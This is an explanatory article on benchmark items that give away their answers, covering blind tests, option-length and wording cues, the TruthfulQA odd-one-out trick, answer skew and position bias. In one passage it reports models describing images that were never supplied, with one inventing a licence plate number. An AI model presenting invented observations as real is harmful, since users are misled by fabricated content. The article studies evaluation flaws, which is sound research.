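# Rewriting benchmark questions that give away their answers

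## What it means to answer a question without its evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks supply the material their questions are about, such as a passage, an image or a video, while others supply none and draw on expert knowledge. The score should show how well a model reads, watches or knows its subject, but it doesn't when the wording of a question lets the model pick the right answer without the material or the knowledge. Benchmark builders disagree about whether to delete such a question, rewrite it, change its format, or keep it and report how much of the benchmark a model can answer this way.

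### One question, answered two ways

Take an invented example. A forty-second video shows a cook making pancakes, and the question reads:

> After burning the first pancake, what does the cook do to keep the next one from burning?
>
> A. Adds sugar to the batter
> B. Turns down the heat under the pan before pouring in more batter
> C. Puts on an apron
> D. Opens the window

The question, answer, options and video together make up one *item*. The *stem* is the text of the question without its options. The *key* is the answer marked as correct, here B, and the *distractors* are the wrong options. The *evidence* is the video. A model that picks at random among the four options has a 25% chance of being right, which is called the *chance level*. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a test of video understanding, has eight options per question, so its chance level is 12.5%.

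The writer intended a model to find the moment when the first pancake comes out black, watch the cook's hands, and match what they do to one of the options. The answer depends on the footage, so B would be wrong if the cook had turned the heat up by mistake.

Without the video, a reader can still tell from the stem that a pancake burned and that the cook wants to prevent a second accident. An apron or a window won't help, and sugar only makes batter brown faster, which leaves B. A model without any knowledge of cooking might also choose B if it had learned from the same writer's other questions that the longest option is usually right.

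Both routes are *shortcuts*, ways to reach the right answer without using the ability that the item should test. A *leak* is anything in the text that makes a shortcut possible. The length of B is a *surface cue*, a leak that predicts the key without bearing on why the key is correct. The mention of burning does bear on the answer, so it is not a surface cue. It is a leak only because it makes the video unnecessary.

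In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a shortcut as any pattern that makes the visual input unnecessary in a task designed to measure visual understanding, wherever the pattern comes from. Their example is a question about the height of a refrigerator in a picture. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall, so a model can do well by remembering that range, without measuring anything in the picture. The definition is strict because even knowledge that we would ordinarily want a model to have can count as a shortcut.

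A *blind test* checks whether an item leaks by having a model or a person answer without the evidence, or without the question itself. *OKBench* (2025), a benchmark built on recent articles, shows the ideal result. People guessed 10% of the answers before reading the article and picked the right option every time afterwards. Results are often less clear. *EpiQAL* (2026) pairs epidemiology questions with a document. When testers removed the document, the average share of exactly right answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12 on one part of the set but stayed at about 0.35 on another, which the paper attributes to partial information in the options.

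### How a question gets into a benchmark

Once candidate items are written, benchmark builders usually put each one through a series of checks, or *screens*, and release those that pass them all. A blind test used as one of these checks is a *blind screen*.

*DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on data videos, which are news or business videos that tell a story through animated charts. Five annotators watched each video in full and wrote stems, options and keys, which took one to two hours a video and produced 28,897 candidates. The builders then gave Gemini-3-Flash the stems and options without the videos, and discarded every candidate it answered correctly. That removed 21,804 candidates, or 75.5%. Luck explains only part of this, because random guessing would match about 21% of the keys in the finished benchmark. Experienced writers following written rules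 for good distractors had still produced many questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

Four reviewers who had written none of the questions checked the remaining 7,093 against the videos, with two reviewers per question. They accepted 80.1% unchanged and another 15.4% after revision, and rejected 4.5%. The released set has 6,775 questions.

In this sequence, revision came only after the blind screen, so candidates that leaked were dropped rather than revised. *SLVMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply what a tutorial video teaches, instead instructed annotators to revise each machine-written item until common sense alone could not answer it. The *Video-MME-v2* team tested questions against leading models while writing them and revised those with language-only shortcuts. Any question they modified later went through the text-only test again and was rechecked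 by people outside the writing team. This retesting matters because new wording can introduce new leaks.

### Why a question fails

Reviewers reject items mainly because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, a model can answer it without seeing the evidence, or it is too easy. Most of these problems can come from either the item's text or the evidence it is based on, and editing can fix only faults in the text.

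Suppose the annotator marked B, but the cook moved the pan to a cooler burner. The video still shows the answer, so the builder can correct the options and the key. Or suppose the cook turned down the heat and also added butter. Then the stem is ambiguous, and the builder can replace it with a narrower one ("What does the cook change on the stove?"). But if the camera cuts away after the burnt pancake and comes back to a finished stack, nobody can tell from the video what the cook did, however the question is worded.

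How often each case occurs varies a good deal. *AgentVidBench* (2026) had two colleagues answer each of its 100 questions without seeing the key, choosing among 26 options. The review led to seven corrected keys, 23 clarified wordings and one replaced question, so nearly all the faults were in the text. In an audit of 1,000 items in *EG-VQA* (2026), by contrast, serious faults outnumbered minor ones. Annotators repaired 24 items with minor faults and removed 44 with serious ones, including questions that the video did not answer. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) has annotators correct a faulty answer where they can and remove the item if the video supports no unique answer.

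When a benchmark tests expert knowledge, the evidence for an answer is the current state of that knowledge rather than a video. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions from many fields. They kept 668 unchanged and repaired 1,143, making sure that each repair preserved what the question was supposed to test. They set the other 689 aside as uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or because an answer required non-standard assumptions. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected set. Wrong answer keys lower scores and questions that give away their answers raise them, so a benchmark with both faults can produce a plausible score because the errors offset each other.

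When a question can be answered without its evidence, the wording is usually at fault. The pancake stem could instead ask what the cook does between the first pancake and the second, with four options of equal length that all describe ordinary kitchen acts. That would remove both the purpose clause and the length cue. Rewording doesn't fix some questions, though. If the video shows a cook turning a pancake with a spatula, and the question is what the cook turns it with, a spatula is the best guess under any honest wording. The builder has to ask about something less predictable, which amounts to writing a new item.

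An item can also be too easy even when the model needs the evidence. One cause is silly distractors, and better ones will fix that. Another is that a single frame answers a question that should require following events over time. In *VGenST-Bench*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) told reviewers to reject reasoning questions of that sort, along with those that had wrong keys, ambiguous options or answers that a model could find without the video. The reviewers rejected 93 of 9,800 questions, and the builders dropped them. The builders could replace faulty videos because a video generator had made all the footage and could make it again from the same scene description. Builders who collect real footage can rarely do this.

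### How researchers came to notice

The problem became widely known in machine learning in 2018, through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). For SNLI, the largest dataset at the time, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% on SNLI, though without the premise it should have done little better than the 34.3% that comes from always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, it got about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

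The cause was the workers' habits. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the entailed hypothesis was that there were "at least three people" there. The neutral hypothesis added a motive (she sells them to provide for her family), and the contradiction contained the word "not". Vague quantities, added purposes and negations recurred across the dataset, and each was a clue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items by whether their classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some gap is expected, because items that one classifier gets wrong tend to be harder for others, but 20 points is a lot.

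They also warned that deleting examples might not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and make it a cue for those.

In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI, and on one dataset it beat the best published result for any system. A high score does not show whether the model is using background knowledge about the world or has learned statistical irregularities in the dataset. Poliak and colleagues distinguished the two, and thought that using background knowledge was perhaps justifiable as part of understanding language, while relying on irregularities is harder to defend. Later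 writers have not always kept this distinction.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, studied tests in which a model answers questions about a passage. They scrambled either the questions or the passages in five datasets, so that the scrambled part carried no useful information, and ran existing models on the altered datasets. The table gives some of their results as accuracies, except for SQuAD, where the score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

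| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN news stories | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the story. SQuAD questions were hard to answer without the passage, which Kaushik and Lipton attributed to the format, since the model must mark a stretch of the passage as its answer. This is still largely true of newer models. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four small language models correctly answered only 2% to 6% of the original SQuAD questions without the passage. They correctly answered 36% to 61% of the BoolQ questions,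 but those are yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

Kaushik and Lipton asked researchers to report question-only and passage-only scores alongside the scores for models given both. They worried that researchers had little reason to do so, since a new dataset may be easier to publish without unflattering results.

### Four responses, and what each does to a score

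A score is evidence for a claim about an ability, and its *construct validity* is how well it supports that claim. Benchmark papers often assume construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of it.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, and 300 of them give away their answers so clearly that every model gets them right. If one model answers 60% of the other 700 correctly and another answers 50%, they score 72% and 65% overall. The leak raises both scores and shrinks the gap between them from ten points to seven. A model that never sees the videos and guesses at random on the other 700 would score 47.5% on average.

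*Deleting* the 300 leaky items brings the first model back to 60%, but that figure describes only the remaining 700. If the leaky items were mostly about everyday events, the benchmark has also lost most of its questions on that subject. *Rewriting* keeps all 1,000 items and the range of subjects, but it works only if the new versions are clean and no harder than they should be, which someone has to check. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) chose deletion when they cleaned the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA. In *Judging by the Cover*, they note that rewritten items need their answers verified again, while deletion leaves only text that somebody has already checked.

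*Changing the format* might mean removing the options and having the model write its answer. This eliminates the 25% floor and any leaks in the options. But some of the first model's 60% was lucky guessing, so its score will probably drop, and the new score won't be directly comparable with the old one. The last response is to *keep* the items and *report* the blind score. The 72% then appears next to the 47.5%, and readers must judge how much of the 72% came from watching the video.

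## How wording and answer patterns give the answer away

The best of these responses depends partly on whether the leak is in a single question or across the whole benchmark. An editor can shorten a long answer in a minute, but editing one question won't help if half the benchmark's answers are the same few numbers.

### Cues in the answer options

Educators studied such cues long before machine learning researchers did. In *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness*, Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965) defined test-wiseness as the capacity to use a test's format or the testing situation to get a high score. Some of the techniques they listed, such as ruling out options by logic, work on any test. Others exploit the test writer's habits, which may include making the right answer longer than the others, qualifying it more carefully, or often putting it in the middle.

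The table gives examples from a guide for medical teachers by Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues (2010), *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*.

| Cue | What the item asks | How a guesser finds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The easiest way to get an update on medical information | The stem calls for a singular answer, and "the internet" is the only singular option |
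| Length | How to treat a two-year-old who walks with his toes pointing inwards | The key explains that the condition usually corrects itself with age, while the distractors are short phrases such as "Referral to an orthopedist" |
| Repeated word | The name for a patient's sense that the world is unreal | "Derealization" contains "real" |
| Exhaustive options | What a blood test will probably show | Three of the five options are low, normal and high blood sugar, so one of the three must be right |
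| Convergence | The type of immunity that oral polio vaccine produces | The key has the most in common with the other options |

The polio item has five options, each a string of three adjectives. "Active" appears in three of them, "artificial" in three and "acquired" in four, and the key is "active, artificial, acquired". The writer probably made the other options by changing a word or two of the key, so the key is the option most like the rest.

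Many of these cues arise because writers take more care over the right answer than over the wrong ones. Al-Faris and colleagues suggest that writers add caveats and explanations to the right answer out of a teacher's habit, while *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* says they do so to make it indisputable. A writer who runs out of plausible wrong answers fills the last slot with a silly one, and a model that writes the wrong answers can leave traces of its own style in them. Few writers seem to notice these cues. In *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, Carter (1986) collected comments on a test full of faulty items and found that seventh-graders were good at using the clues, while teachers seemed unaware of giving any.

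People can use these cues when they have little else to go on. In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985), 39 entering medical students averaged about 65% on items that measured skill with such cues. In an ordinary exam, though, the cues help less. For *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* (2018), Pham, Besanko and colleagues wrote flawed and clean versions of 100 medical questions and split them between two groups totalling 263 students. Making the correct option the longest raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.66, and using silly distractors raised it from 0.47 to 0.51. But only four of the ten flaws had the effect the researchers predicted.

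Other studies have also found that flaws in questions have weak effects on difficulty. Moore, in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, suggests that this is because a simple count of flaws mixes two kinds with opposite effects: those that give the answer away and those that confuse people, such as an unclear stem. Moore's data on 1,230 items support only half of this explanation. Confusing flaws made people 14% to 29% slower, but flaws that give the answer away did not measurably speed them up.

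AI benchmarks contain the same cues. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that, before revision, the correct answer was the longest option in over 55% of its questions, compared with an expected 25%. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong answers, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones. The team reduced these patterns and argued that any that remained would help all models equally, so comparisons between models would still be valid.

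That argument holds only if all models rely on length to the same degree, which is doubtful because models that know the answer don't need a cue. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave models 839 questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in the health professions. Always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model configuration scored 94.8%, and the researchers found no clear link between surface cues and the models' success.

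But answer length can sway a model that is uncertain. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested vision-language models on questions whose right answer was shorter than the wrong one. It tracked which option one model favoured at each layer, across 200 bird images. On average, the model favoured the long wrong option from layer 14, well before it typically settled on an answer at layer 24. Length often outweighed the image when the visual differences were subtle. So a benchmark with long correct answers probably inflates weak models' scores more than strong models', and one with short correct answers may lower weak models' scores.

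### How TruthfulQA was gamed

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its first multiple-choice version lists one true answer and usually four or five false ones. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple program could pick the true answer about two thirds of the time without seeing the question.

One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and its four options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. In 1965, Millman, Bishop and Ebel listed the rule of choosing neither option when two imply each other and only one answer is allowed. Turner and Kurzeja examined 256 questions and estimated that at least a quarter could be answered just by eliminating options in this way.

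Turner and Kurzeja's other trick was to pick the odd one out. Another item asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. The options are that you drown, you die, you fall in (listed twice), you fall in love with yourself, or nothing happens. The last of these stands out and is correct. Always choosing the odd one out would score 73%, against 22% for random guessing. They calculated that applying whichever trick left fewer options would score 79.6%, though they later thought this slightly too high. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks given only the options, and it scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which was given the questions too, had scored 60% at its release.

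In the polio item the key was the option most like the others, but here it is the least like them, because the writers made the distractors differently. Distractors made by varying the key all resemble it, while distractors that restate one falsehood resemble each other more than they resemble the key.

Lin and colleagues included the restatements in TruthfulQA because they designed the benchmark for models that write their own answers. A grader compares each answer with lists of true and false ones, and paraphrases help the lists cover more of what a model might write. In the multiple-choice version, they scored each option separately by the probability the model assigned to it, so the options never appeared together in a prompt. The restatements began to give away the answer when other researchers put all the options in one prompt and asked the model to choose.

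TruthfulQA's creators responded to Turner's analysis with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a version with two options per question. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception, and matched it to the true one in format and length where they could. They also argued that scores on the old version are probably still valid, because nearly all capable models did worse with the full set of options than with two. If the extra options had helped models find the answer, those models should have done better with the full set. This evidence is weaker than it looks because guessing scores 50% with two options and about 22% with the full set, so a model that knew few of the answers could sometimes spot the odd one out in the full set and still do better on the new version. The creators recommend the new version because future models may exploit the old one.

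With two options there is no odd one out, but other cues remain. Namjoo and colleagues found that about 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference arises naturally, because the true answer to a question built on a misconception is often "no". Their classifier correctly labels 69% of the answers using six surface features.

### Cues in the question

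The stem of the pancake question gave away the answer by mentioning the burning. Questions about medical scans often have a similar problem. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives examples from two older datasets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, including "Which organ is part of the urinary system?" The question was meant to test whether a model could recognise an organ in the scan, but it describes the organ by its function, so basic anatomy is enough to narrow the answer to a few organs without the image. Another example is a question about which disease is visible in the right lung. Pneumonia is a frequent answer to questions about lungs, so a model can guess it whatever the image shows. For a question about a knee, it can guess osteoarthritis.

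*MedQA-MM* (2026) took six datasets of medical image questions and withheld different parts of each item. With the image withheld, scores were considerably higher when the question was shown with the options than when the options were shown alone. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because nobody can apply medical knowledge without knowing the question, but it also means the image was unnecessary for many items.

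They also found a rarer leak, in which text inside the image reveals the answer. A builder can erase the text if the image stays medically valid without it. Otherwise, the builder has to remove or redesign the item.

### Matching words instead of meanings

People who write a complete answer tend to repeat the main words of the question. If the distractors lack those words, a model can find the correct answer by matching words between the question and the options.

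Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a dataset of questions about images in which each person has a tag, such as person1. One item asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The correct answer is that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, which repeats both tags and the word "dress". One wrong answer is "She does not approve", and another mentions a store that isn't in the question. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that the correct answer shared the most tags with the question in 67.8% of items.

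To see whether models relied on this, Ye and Kovashka replaced the tags in the keys with pronouns and put the question's tags into the distractors. For a question about person2, the distractor "He used the wrong ingredients" became "person2 used the wrong ingredients". A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but the models' scores fell significantly. Ye and Kovashka acknowledge that the unfamiliar phrasing alone may explain part of the fall. They also looked for the word in each option whose removal hurt a model's performance most. It was usually a repeated word, a pronoun or a word showing verb tense, and was seldom related to what was happening in the picture.

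A model can also find an answer by matching words in the question to words in the passage. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang et al., 2021) measured the effect of this shortcut with pairs of items made from SQuAD. Each pair had an easy version that the shortcut could solve and a hard version that required recognising a paraphrase.

One of their questions is "Who was named the most influential music girl?", an odd phrase that came from machine-translating the original into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The passage reports that *Forbes* rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician and that she released an album with Lisa. To choose between the two women, a model has to match the question to the *Forbes* rating, which has the same meaning in different words. The easy version drops the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person in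 the passage and the word "who" is enough to find her. In a second set of pairs, the easy passage contained a sentence that closely matched the question's wording, while the hard passage had only a paraphrase of that sentence.

Lai and colleagues then trained two models on mixtures with between 0% and 90% easy questions. After training on hard questions only, an older reading model called BiDAF scored 69% on the hard test questions from the first set. When 90% of its training questions were easy, it scored 55%, while its score on the easy test questions stayed fairly steady. One passage reported that Martin Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. When the question was what year he graduated, BiDAF trained on mostly easy questions looked only for a date and could no longer identify the right one. BERT, a stronger model, also did worse on hard questions as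 the share of easy ones rose. A check by hand found that 6 of 36 hard questions did not need the paraphrase, so the pairs were not perfect.

A blind test would miss this shortcut because the model still needs the passage to find a name or date. A builder could remove the shortcut by adding another person or date to the passage, without changing the question.

### Questions that need only part of the evidence

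A *multi-hop* question should require facts from two or more places. HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, usually supplies ten paragraphs per question, two of which contain the necessary facts. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses an item that asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 college basketball tournament plays for. One paragraph names the player as Buddy Hield, and another gives his team. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about a professional basketball player, so a model can find the team without learning who won the award.

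To find out how common this was, they built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts across paragraphs. It scored 67 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, about as well as the leading systems designed to combine paragraphs. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs answered over 80% of the questions.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) designed *MuSiQue* to prevent this. They linked single-fact questions so that the answer to one was a term in the next. For example, "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "In which city was Steven Spielberg born?" combine into "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" The combined question requires both steps only if the second question is unanswerable without Spielberg's name. If the passages mention just one birthplace, a model can skip the first step. The team therefore hid the linking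 term and discarded pairs whose second question a model could still answer. They also added paragraphs with competing answers. A model limited to one paragraph at a time scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets, though the questions were also harder overall.

### Answers that come up too often

Some leaks can't be seen in any single question. If the answer to questions like "How many chairs are in this room?" is usually a small number, a model can do well by guessing a small number. Brown and colleagues found that in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos of indoor spaces, over half of the counting questions have an answer of three or fewer, and a simple program scores well by always answering "2". In VSI-Bench questions about the order in which objects appear, "clock" is part of the correct order 50 times, always in fourth place. CV-Bench, a test of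 image understanding, has questions about which object is closer, and "keyboard" is correct whenever it is a choice.

Some of these patterns reflect the world. Most rooms have only a few chairs, and the room size estimates in VSI-Bench cluster around 17 square metres because many rooms are about that big. Other patterns are accidents of which scenes the builders sampled or how they generated the questions, which is probably why a clock always comes fourth.

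Models pick up both kinds readily. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions generated the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score on the benchmark rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, but its score without the videos rose almost as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%, so the gain is weak evidence of better spatial understanding. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.0% without the videos, so the model had also learned subtler patterns.

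A builder has to fix this by changing the mix, adding rooms with many chairs or dropping some of those with few, because rewording individual questions would not help. A skew in the position of the correct answer is easier to fix, since shuffling the options is enough to remove it from a benchmark. In Spain's 2009 entrance exam for medical specialists, the correct answer was too often the third or fourth option, according to *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*. The imbalance was gone a year later.

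### Wording, memory and general knowledge

A model can also answer blind when the wording has no flaws. It may have seen the item during training. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice questions, estimates that 47% of TruthfulQA's items are on the web. Balancing the length of the options doesn't fix this problem, and the surest solution is to write new questions. The model may also answer correctly because it knows what is typical, in which case the builder needs a less predictable example, such as an unusually small refrigerator.

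A benchmark can avoid one flaw and still have another. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, Brown and colleagues found that using a larger language model improved scores more than showing the images did, which suggests that models were answering from knowledge. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model hardly helped without the video, so general knowledge was of little use, but the benchmark's answers were badly skewed.

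Sometimes a model can answer the same item through either a trick or a reasonable inference. Balepur and colleagues describe one with the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, where the soda can is correct. A model given only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and choose the can for that reason. Balepur and colleagues consider the second approach less of a problem, because the model is in effect answering the intended question. Adding another drink to the distractors would prevent the first approach but not the second.

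## How leaks are detected and measured

Benchmark builders seldom find leaks by rereading their questions, so they test for them. Usually they give a model only part of an item and check whether it can still find the answer. The simplest method uses an existing model without further training, and the most thorough trains a model on the benchmark's text to learn any patterns in it.

### Telling a leak from a lucky guess

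One run of a blind test is weak evidence about whether a particular question leaks its answer, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a benchmark builder drops every question that a model answers correctly in one blind run, about 250 of every 1,000 questions that don't leak will be dropped because of lucky guesses.

Repeating the test with the options in a new order each time makes luck matter less. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, screened exam questions for Ukrainian judges by having Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 choose among each item's options eight times without seeing the stem. If the model guesses afresh each time, the probability that it finds the key exactly k times is

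C(8, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(8 − k)

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight tries succeed. This comes to 0.023 for five hits, 0.004 for six and almost nothing for seven or eight, so a guesser gets five or more with probability 0.027. Ovcharov rejected items with at least five hits, which sacrifices about 27 clean questions in 1,000 instead of 250. A threshold of four hits would sacrifice 114.

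A strict threshold can miss partial leaks, however. Suppose two of the four options are so implausible that the model always rules them out and picks at random between the other two. It then finds the key half the time and reaches five hits with probability 0.36, so the screen misses the item nearly two times in three. Reliably separating such an item from a clean one would require more runs.

The calculation also assumes that the guesses are independent, which is only roughly true. Four options have 24 possible orders, so eight random draws often repeat one, and a model run without randomness will then repeat its answer. Ovcharov calculated that these repeats make little difference. A bigger problem is that a model may pick the same option in every order because of its content. A preference unrelated to the right answer will still match the key a quarter of the time, and the model will then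 score eight out of eight on a clean item. The average over a whole benchmark is safer evidence, because such preferences average out to a score of 25%. Haiku averaged 38.3% on the judges' exam.

A tester can also check a blind test by running it on questions where it should find no leak. LEXam, a set of law exam questions from Swiss universities, has 1,655 four-option items whose options only point to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii". Without the stem, a model has nothing to recognise in the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 each scored 22.8% on these items, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test did not produce a false leak.

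### What models score without the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without showing them the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The table shows three of the models on three of the benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU whose builders had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Each cell gives accuracy with the images and then without.

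| Benchmark | Chance level | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | about 20% | 61.5%, 43.8% | 63.5%, 44.9% | 68.8%, 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 65.5%, 43.9% | 65.9%, 49.2% | 77.8%, 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 76.0%, 47.9% | 68.0%, 49.6% | 81.0%, 44.6% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images overstates leaks, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions in this study. If a model scores 80% on such questions with the scans and guesses at random without them, it will score about 50% without them and keep 62.5% of its accuracy, even though nothing has leaked.

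A better estimate corrects for lucky guesses. If a share p of the items leak so clearly that the model always gets them right, and it guesses the rest at chance level c, its blind score b is p + (1 − p)c. Solving for p gives (b − c) / (1 − c). For the imaginary benchmark with 300 leaky items in 1,000 and a blind score of 47.5%, the formula correctly gives (0.475 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.30. By this rough estimate, 26% to 33% of MMMU-Pro's items leak, depending on the model, and 15% to 31% of MicroVQA's. These shares are much lower than 70% to 80%, but still high for benchmarks that should require images.

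Gemini 3 Pro led on all three benchmarks with the images and came last on all three without them, so a benchmark builder can't assume that the strongest model will find the most leaks. Using several models finds more leaks but also counts more lucky guesses. At least one of the three models correctly answered 77% of the MicroVQA questions without the images, but if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

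The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues asked each question as if the image were attached, and the models often described an image that wasn't there. When they asked for the number on a licence plate in a missing photograph, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. They then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its score fell on all three benchmarks in the table, and on MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

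Benchmark builders commonly test for leaks by asking a model to guess the answers without seeing the images, which may underestimate leaks. Asadi and colleagues suspect that when a model behaves as though it can see an image, it draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They inferred this from the scores and did not look inside the model. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmarks in training.

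Wording had a smaller effect in the options-only test. Ovcharov tried five phrasings on each of three models, and each model's best and worst scores differed by 3 to 6 points.

Testers must also decide how to handle a model's refusals. Brown and colleagues counted refusals by GPT-4o as wrong answers, while Ovcharov left out replies that contained no readable choice. Counting refusals as wrong lowers the blind score, but a refusal isn't evidence that the question is free of leaks.

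Even a careful blind test shows only that a model *can* answer without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that when a model does receive an image, the output alone does not reveal whether the model ignored it. Matching answers with and without the image hint that it did, but the model could also have used the image and reached the same answer.

A blind score doesn't show whether a model's answers came from the wording, general knowledge or a memory of the item from training. Ovcharov checked for memory by hiding one distractor and asking the model to supply it word for word. A model can't work out a distractor from knowledge of the law, because an examiner made it up. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases. It was no better at answering those items blind than the others, so memory probably doesn't explain its blind score.

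### Allowing for position habit

Some models favour a particular slot regardless of what the options say. In Ovcharov's test on 8,128 of the judges' exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, picked A 92% of the time. When the tester shuffles the options, a *position habit* like this scores only 25%, because the key is equally likely to be in any slot. But Ovcharov ran each question once, in the published order, and the exam has more keys at A than in any other slot, so always picking A would score above 25%.

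The score expected from a model's habit of favoring certain answer positions alone is calculated by multiplying how often the model picks each position by how often the correct answer is there, then adding the products.

| Slot | Llama picks it | Key is there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| B | 0% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| C | 7% | 24.1% | 1.7% |
| D | 1% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | 28.6% |

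With unrounded figures the total is 28.7%, so Llama's blind score of 29.2% exceeds it by only half a percentage point. DeepSeek R1 had a lower blind score, 25.7%, but it tended to pick the later slots, where the key is less common. That tendency alone would have produced a score of only 24.2%, so its excess was 1.5 points, three times Llama's. Judged by raw scores alone, Llama would have seemed to be the model picking up clues from the options.

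Excesses this small can be detected only in large samples. For a score near 25%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 400 questions and about 1 with 8,128.

The subtraction can also remove too much if the keys are badly skewed. Suppose the correct answer is A in 70% of items and B, C and D in 10% each. A model that gets every item right will pick A 70% of the time, and the formula will count 52 of its 100 points as habit, although the model has no such habit.

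The tester can avoid this problem by running every item four times, with the key at A, then B, then C, then D, and the distractors in the same relative order. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the key at A is how often it picks A, and the same goes for the other slots. The four rates add up to 100%, so they average 25% however strongly the model favors some slots. A model that always picks A, for example, will score 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Any average reliably above 25% must come from the content of the options.

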